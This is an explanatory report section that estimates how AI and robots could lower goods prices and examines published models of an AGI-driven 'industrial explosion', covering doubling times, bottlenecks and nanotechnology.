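The cost of materials and energy, traced far enough back along the supply chain, consists of pay, the cost of machines and buildings, payments for land and minerals, profit, and tax. National accounts divide national income in much the same way. Pay for work is between half and two-thirds of that income in most rich countries, so labour along the whole chain should account for roughly that share of an average product's price. The table divides the chair's price using invented figures that fit this share.

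| Stage | Labour | Machines and buildings | Land and minerals | Profit and tax | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chair factory | $15 | $5 | $1 | $4 | $25 |
| Timber, metal and other materials | $14 | $8 | $5 | $3 | $30 |
| Energy | $2 | $3 | $3 | $2 | $10 |
| Freight, warehouses and shops | $24 | $5 | $3 | $3 | $35 |
| Whole chain | $55 | $21 | $12 | $12 | $100 |

Free labour in the chair factory alone would lower the price to $85, and free labour along the whole supply chain would lower it to $45. If robots did all the work along the chain at 30% of the cost of people, the chair would cost $61.50. If they did only a fifth of that work, the chair would cost about $92.

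Machines and buildings would also become cheaper, because people make those too. If their costs break down in the same way as the chair's, free labour everywhere would eventually bring the chair's price down to about $30, or to about $18 if profit and tax shrink in proportion to the price. Land and minerals account for most of that $18. To reach $10, the chair would need less timber and metal, or cheaper sources of them. Rising output could instead make land and ore scarcer. Way and colleagues find that better methods of extracting fossil fuels have only offset the loss of easily reached deposits, so inflation-adjusted prices of coal, oil and gas are about what they were 140 years ago.

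(The later fall from $45 to $30 depends on machines that build machines, which the next section discusses.)

#### What AI trends say about these costs

None of the AI capability trends in this report measures production costs. Time horizons and the Epoch Capabilities Index concern work done on a computer, such as design, bookkeeping and sales. If such work accounts for $20 of the chair's $55 of labour, AGI that did it for free would lower the price to $80 without any robots. Robot tests concern the physical work that makes up the other $35, but they usually measure success rates and speed rather than cost.

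No capability series covers the remaining $45 for machines, buildings, land, minerals, profit and tax. AI could still reduce some of these costs, for example by designing a chair that uses half as much timber or by finding new ore deposits. Estimating the reduction would require records of material use and prices rather than test scores.

### AI in factories

The best field evidence on manufacturing comes from US Census Bureau surveys. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that 22.8% of about 28,500 plants used any AI in 2021. Adoption was far lower when weighted by how intensively plants used AI. Large plants, plants with structured management and plants that already used cloud computing were more likely to use AI.

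*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) combined the surveys for 2017 and 2021 with plants' economic records to study how AI affected productivity. It defined AI broadly, as machines that learn about their environment and then make predictions, recommendations or decisions. One example is a camera system that checks finished products for defects.

At first, AI made plants less productive. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with 1.33% lower total factor productivity, which is output per unit of all inputs combined. If input prices stay the same, unit costs rise by about as much. A second method, designed to isolate AI's causal effect, gave a loss of roughly 44%, which would raise unit costs by more than half. McElheran and colleagues apply the 44% figure only to plants on the margin of adopting AI, and do not expect digitally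 advanced plants to lose nearly as much.

The losses seem to come from reorganising production. Plants that used AI held more half-finished goods, bought more industrial robots and cut staff. Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from giving up management practices that had worked well. Some of the benefit also appeared in plants without AI, which had about 40% higher labour productivity if their firm used AI in other plants.

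Plants that survived this period later grew faster on average. Among younger plants, AI use one standard deviation higher was associated with about 2% higher growth in labour productivity between 2017 and 2021, or roughly half a percent a year. That is far too little to make goods cheap by itself. McElheran and colleagues did not know exactly when each plant adopted AI, and their performance data end in 2022, so they can't say when the gains outweigh the early losses or how large the gains eventually become.

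The AI in these surveys is also much weaker than today's. Current systems could make better predictions and perhaps help managers plan the reorganisation. But firms would still have to rearrange production lines, retrain staff and clear backlogs of half-finished goods. If these are the main causes of the early losses, newer AI will shorten the dip in productivity less than one would expect from its test scores.

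## Models of robots that build factories

The chair in the previous section becomes very cheap only if robots also build the machines and factories that make it. Some researchers expect this to start an "industrial explosion", in which physical production grows far faster than it ever has. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar make the case in Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note.

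The argument is that labor limits growth today, because a company that buys more machines also needs people to run them, and factories can't make workers. If AGI could control robots well enough to do all physical work, factories could make their own workforce. Robots would dig the ore, smelt the metal, build the machine tools and assemble more robots. The whole network of mines and factories would copy itself, although no single robot would. As long as much of the output went back into production, each round of building would make the next one larger. Physical output might then double every year or so instead of every few decades.

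Davidson and Hadshar describe three stages. First, AI directs human workers, for example by watching through a phone camera and advising each person. Next, robots replace those workers, and robot factories build more robot factories. Finally, nanotechnology, in the sense of atomic-scale machines, builds almost anything that physics allows.

They estimate that AI-directed human labour could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers would produce twice as much, better management would triple firms' output, and twice as many people would do manual work. The threefold gain from management looks too high. Damon Binder's series *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026) cites American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces only about 50% more than an average one from the same inputs. Binder, a senior researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, thinks AGI could close about a third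 of the gap between plants. That would reduce the total gain to less than fivefold. The extra workers would also still need machines and materials.

### Growth and doubling times

The speed of the robot stage depends on two numbers. Let *r* be net output per unit of capital, meaning the value that a dollar's worth of machines and buildings produces in a year after paying for materials and replacing what wears out. Let *s* be the share of that output that goes into new machines and buildings. The growth rate is then

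*g* = *r* · *s*,

and the industrial doubling time, in which the industry doubles its own stock of machines and factories, is 0.69/*g* years.

Suppose an automated industry has $100 million of capital and a net output of $69 million a year. If it reinvests all of that output, its capital doubles in a year. Doubling takes two years if it reinvests half and five years if it reinvests a fifth.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate *r* from American manufacturing, which produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (They write billions, evidently by mistake.) They divide capital by output and get a doubling time of about two years. The formula above gives 1.4 years, because new machines start producing before the whole stock has doubled. They then allow for labour costs, round-the-clock operation and better management, and arrive at a year or less. But they end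 the same appendix by saying that the first doublings would probably take "a few years", so the estimate is quite loose.

Davidson and Hadshar's second method estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. If a $100,000 robot does six times as much work as a labourer who earns $40,000 a year, it earns back its price in five months. They rightly give this method less weight. The robot earns that much only while human wages set the price of its work, and five months is hardly enough time to build the factory for the next robots.

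### What American industry data imply

Factories depend on mines, power stations and freight companies, which need capital of their own. Binder includes all of them by using input-output tables for 398 American industries. If *x* lists the output of each industry, then

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *gBx*.

*A* is the matrix of purchases from the previous section, *D* covers replacing worn-out equipment, and *B* lists the capital each industry needs per dollar of yearly output. In the equation, everything produced is either used up, used as a replacement or added to the capital stock. The largest *g* that satisfies it is the fastest rate at which the whole system can grow, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed.

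In a model with a single industry, if each dollar of annual output uses up 50 cents of materials and 10 cents of equipment, and requires 80 cents of capital, then 1 = 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.8*g*, where *g* is the annual growth rate. The industry grows 50% a year and doubles in 1.4 years.

Binder starts with free labour and adds one obstacle at a time. The table converts his growth rates into doubling times in months.

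| Obstacles included | Machines used as much as today | Staffed day and night, with normal stops | Machines never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, labour is free | 14 | 10 | 6 |
| Cost of robots and computers | 15 | 11 | 7 |
| Costlier mining and energy | 16 | 12 | 7 |
| Construction and delivery delays | 18 | 14 | 9 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 36 | 26 | 15 |

Consumption makes the largest difference. In the last row, consumers get roughly 40 to 50% of the output that could have gone into growth. People today consume about four-fifths of what the economy produces. If they also consumed four-fifths of the robot economy's net output, the 14 months in the middle column would become nearly six years.

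Robot costs also matter more than Binder sometimes suggests. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a shorter version of the argument, he writes that a tenfold increase in the cost of robots and chips would not slow growth significantly. But in his series, that increase lengthens the doubling time at today's machine use from 1.2 to 2.1 years. A cost error of that size is quite possible, because his central case relies on an estimate of the brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 or more.

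### From today's factories to a billion robots

The doubling times in the table apply to an economy that already has the fastest-growing mix of industries. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today, compared with 17% in that mix, and primary metals make up 0.6%, compared with nearly 7%. Binder estimates that electricity generation would take about four years after AGI to double, and another two years to double again.

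He also expects prices of physical goods to rise at first, because investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. An industrial explosion could therefore begin several years before goods in general become cheap.

Going from 100,000 robots to one billion takes 13.3 doublings (log₂ 10,000). That would take about 13 years if the number of robots doubled every year, and just under seven if it doubled every six months.

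Existing factories with human workers can make the first robots, which shortens the early part of the growth. Binder expects production to reach tens of millions of robots within a few years. If 20 million robots existed after four years, reaching a billion would take another 5.6 doublings. At one year per doubling, the whole process would take just under ten years.

In *How quickly could robots scale up?*, Todd considers converting car factories to make robots, much as car companies switched to planes and tanks in the Second World War. The world makes about 90 million cars a year, which at 1,500 kilograms each is 135 billion kilograms. If a robot weighs 80 kilograms and half the capacity is lost in the conversion, the same factories could make about 840 million robots a year. Todd rounds this to a billion and thinks the conversion might take less than five years. He notes that without car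 factories, going from 10,000 robots a year to a billion would take 17 years if output doubled annually.

Weight is a crude measure of how hard something is to make. By the parts count given earlier, 840 million humanoids would need about 1,700 times as many planetary gear units as the world now produces. Todd reprints a comment from a reader who argues that these robots have more in common with surgical robots and chip-making equipment than with cars, and that mass production would take 20 years. The reader gives no data to support the 20-year estimate, but is probably right that the supply of precise parts matters more than factory space.

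Companies can build or convert a factory in less than a year. Denain and Rivière report that Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and that Ford converted a plant in Louisville to make electric cars in eight to ten months. Whole industries take longer to build, and the United States needed four years to create a synthetic rubber industry in the Second World War, even with massive government funding.

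The top of Denain and Rivière's plausible range for 2030 is 10 million humanoids a year. To reach Todd's 840 million a year within another two years, output would have to double about every four months, which would need a lot of help from AI and robots. Todd guesses that superintelligent AI could make the build-up two to ten times as fast as historical ones.

### The start date and whether AGI would solve robotics

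These calculations all measure time from the moment when AGI exists and can run robots that do nearly all physical work, and none of them gives a date for that moment. Binder writes that nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050.

Suppose one forecaster expects AGI in 2028, capable robots a year later, and a billion of them seven years after that, in 2036. Another expects AGI in 2045, capable robots five years later, and a billion of them 13 years after that, in 2063. Both could be using Binder's model. Agreeing on the doubling time would remove only six of the 27 years between their forecasts.

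The delay between AGI and capable robots has received less attention than the doubling time. Davidson and Hadshar expect physical work to be automated after mental work, because physical work is more varied and data on it are expensive to collect, but they don't say how long after.

Binder expects a short wait. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also learn to operate machines, because remote jobs such as mechanical engineering and animation require spatial reasoning, physical prediction and continual learning. He also thinks existing robot bodies are good enough for much of the work. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and some amputees farm and weld with a split hook, a prosthesis with two rigid fingers and no sense of touch.

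The hooks are good evidence that much physical work doesn't require a human-like hand. But their users can still feel some of the force through the arm and shoulder, and have spent a lifetime learning how objects behave.

The claim about remote jobs depends on the definition of AGI. Under the definition used here, a system could qualify without being able to react within a fraction of a second. The language models in the robot tests described earlier were far too slow to control a legged robot directly. AGI could train a faster controller instead, as Claude models have begun to do in simulation. The length of the wait would then depend partly on how many trials the controller needed on real machines.

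Having skilled plumbers and electricians do their normal jobs through remotely controlled robots for a month could help show whether the robots are limited by their control or by their bodies. If the workers managed at a reasonable speed, AGI would mainly have to learn to control the robots. If they failed even with good controls, someone would first have to develop better hands or sensors. AGI could help with that, but the development would add time that Binder's doubling times don't include.

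### Weak links and scarce inputs

Economists have reached the idea of explosive growth through a different argument. In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) ask whether AI could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, at 30% a year instead of 3%. Output would then double every 2.3 years. Part of their argument is that a larger economy produces more inventions, so doubling every input, including AI workers, more than doubles output. They consider nine counterarguments, including regulation, production bottlenecks and the difficulty of making AI do what people intend. Epoch AI, in *Explosive Growth from AI*, calls the theoretical case "strong but not unfaltering evidence".

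The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that research has become much less productive. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that growth can still accelerate if the returns to research fall slowly enough. The objection doesn't affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new technology after AGI and capable robots. In his model, the economy grows by copying machines that can already be made.

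Jones and Tonetti's work on what they call weak links poses a more serious objection to Binder. They find that machine productivity has historically grown at least three percentage points a year faster than worker productivity. Automation therefore helps mainly by moving tasks from slowly improving people to rapidly improving machines. When they freeze the set of automated tasks in their historical calculations, productivity growth falls dramatically, even though the machines keep improving. But most tasks depend on each other, so the tasks still done by people limit total output. Automation still accelerates growth in their model, but the acceleration is "remarkably slow".

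Binder replies that people freed from automated tasks can move to the remaining ones. If one task in 20 still needs people, output can grow 20-fold before labour runs short. He expects automation to reach the last tasks by then.

This reply is stronger when fewer tasks still need people. A 20-fold increase takes 4.3 doublings, but if a fifth of all tasks still needed people, growth would reach its limit at five times today's output, after 2.3 doublings. The reply also assumes that an accountant can become a competent electrician within a few years. The two sides disagree mostly about whether automation will be nearly complete. Binder himself says that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting incomplete automation, and that they may be right.

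#### Components hidden in the data

A scarce component can limit production even if it costs little. Readers of Binder's series gave the example of advanced chips, which come from a very complex industry with long lead times. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the capital a robot economy needs and that companies can order more capacity early. But he conceded that he might have missed a bottleneck within a larger industry.

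Precision gears are a small part of the machinery industry in dollars, yet they limit how many humanoids the world could build today. Input-output tables record how much industries spend, so a shortage of one part may hardly appear in them. Such shortages probably wouldn't stop growth for good, since people or robots can build more gear factories, but they could delay the first few doublings.

#### Mines and energy

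As mines use up the best deposits, they need more equipment for each ton of metal. Binder tests how much this matters by raising the capital needs of all mining and drilling. A fivefold increase lengthens the doubling time from 11 months to 17, and a 20-fold increase lengthens it to just over four years. He expects an increase of only two or three times for copper, nickel, lead and zinc, which would make very little difference.

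Oil is the main problem, because building an economy four times as large with today's methods would use up most of the reserves. Coal would last longer, but burning that much would be catastrophic for the climate. With fully electric production, Binder estimates a doubling time of about 18 months with solar power and 17 with nuclear. The solar figure assumes batteries that store four hours of electricity. One reader considered this far too little, and Binder agreed, so the solar figure is probably too optimistic.

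#### Construction time and permits

Long construction times slow growth because the steel and machines in a half-finished factory produce nothing. If buildings tie up capital for an average of two years before they become useful, Binder's doubling time rises from 11 months to 17.

Binder's calculations treat a mine as an ordinary plant that needs expensive equipment. But a new mine often takes more than ten years to go from discovery to production, and exploration, negotiation and permits take up much of that time. In the part of the series that looks for faster growth, Binder assumes that AGI removes all regulatory delays and that crews build as fast as anyone ever has. His figures in that part therefore describe what would be physically possible under very permissive rules.

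Waiting for a permit doesn't have to slow growth as much as slow building does, because companies can apply before they buy any steel. But if the economy doubled every year, the number of applications would too, and after five years planning offices would receive 32 times as many. They would have to decide much faster, perhaps with AI, or growth would slow to the pace of their decisions. Faster decisions also wouldn't remove local political opposition to building, which American data centres already face.

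### Buyers and governments

Growth also requires demand for the output. One reader of Binder's series asked who would buy a car every other day. Another replied that automated factories could keep building for their owners even if ordinary people didn't want more goods, for example during an arms race.

Demand may not limit growth for the first few doublings. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or more than 3.3 doublings. But people would need money to buy these things, and many would have lost their jobs to robots. Demand would depend a lot on who owned the robots and whether governments shared out the income.

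Governments might also forbid or limit robot factories. Binder thinks regulation would slow the build-up but not stop it, because any country that allowed robots would soon become much richer than its neighbours. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Forethought's Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to build industry.

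Competition is a strong argument against a ban by one country acting alone. It is weaker in the early years, when only a few companies have AGI and a few suppliers make the chips. Binder's article mentions that the United States temporarily restricted exports of Claude Fable 5, days after its release. Governments that controlled access to AGI like this could delay robot factories elsewhere, at least until other countries developed similar AI. The forum user who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder thinks Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but offers "very little about its likelihood". That seems fair, since the calculations are mostly about what machines could do, with very few about what governments would allow.

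### Estimates of even faster growth

Other critics think a doubling time of one year is too long. Binder himself gets four to eight months when he allows the robot economy a wider range of production methods. It would need no offices or driver's cabs, and it could use cheap machines that wear out quickly. It could also use older methods. A steel mill from 1947 needs many more workers than a modern one but less machinery per ton of steel, which is a worthwhile trade-off if robot labour costs almost nothing.

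Binder calculates that the growth rate American industry could reach with free labour has more than halved since 1947. Companies kept replacing workers with machinery, so they needed more capital for each unit of output. Technical progress has made workers far more productive without making it easier for machines to produce more machines.

This weakens Davidson and Hadshar's argument that growth would keep accelerating. They use learning curves from other industries to estimate that the number of robots would double one to five times before the cost of a robot halved. Halving the cost would double the growth rate. If each halving took three doublings, and the first doubling took a year, the 13.3 doublings to a billion robots would take less than six years instead of 13. But some of the cost savings in those learning curves probably came from using less labour, which is already cheap in a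 robot economy, so savings of that kind would speed up growth much less.

Delays also matter more as growth gets faster. In Binder's simplest model, with everything reinvested, the growth rate satisfies

*g* = *r* · e^(−*gL*),

where *L* is the delay in years before new capital starts to produce. If *r* is 0.8 and *L* is one year, the economy doubles in 17 months. Raising *r* tenfold shortens this only to about five months, although without the delay it would be one month. To double within weeks, the economy would need much quicker construction as well as more productive machines.

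Making everything smaller might achieve both. An engineer who commented on Binder's series had made a cruder estimate for a machine shop that copies itself. He reasoned that most industrial processes run five times as fast in machines one-fifth the size, and got a doubling time of about five weeks. He listed ovens and electric motors among the exceptions. The tiny machines would also have to build larger ones before they could make most useful goods.

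Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate an upper limit on how fast robots could multiply. Fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks, so they think robots might eventually double in days or weeks. A commenter on their post suggests growing biological robots that would then build ordinary factories.

Animals are a generous comparison because they eat food that other organisms have already made. A fly doesn't mine metal, refine silicon or generate electricity, so its doubling time is more comparable to that of a robot assembled from ready-made parts than to that of a whole industrial economy.

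#### Nanotechnology

The third stage goes back to proposals by the engineer Eric Drexler. In *Nanosystems* (1992), he described factories in which tiny machines hold reactive molecules in exact positions and join them step by step. He calculated that such a factory could make its own weight in products in about an hour. If it could also make copies of itself, its doubling time would be far shorter than any in Binder's table.

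The Nobel-winning chemist Richard Smalley argued in 2001 that such machines could not work as described because their "fingers" would be too fat to fit around the reacting atoms and too sticky to let them go. Drexler replied that his designs don't need such fingers, and that enzymes and ribosomes in living cells position molecules well enough to build with them. Smalley answered that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, where nobody can make steel or silicon chips. Cells show that molecular machines can copy themselves, but cells make a limited range of materials, and Drexler's machines would have to work in quite different conditions.

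Experiments have demonstrated parts of what Drexler's proposal needs. In 1989, researchers at IBM used the tip of a microscope to arrange 35 xenon atoms into the company's initials. They worked near absolute zero, and the atoms only rested on a metal surface. Other groups later used similar tips to make and break single chemical bonds. In 2013, chemists at the University of Manchester reported an artificial molecular machine that joined amino acids in a set order. It took hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds several a second.

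Nobody has built an artificial molecular machine that can make a wide range of products, including copies of itself. Forecasters therefore can't extend a trend of falling costs or rising speeds, as they can for solar modules or industrial robots. A superintelligent AI might find a workable design much sooner than people would, but it would probably still have to test many chemical reactions in a laboratory, and nobody knows how many.
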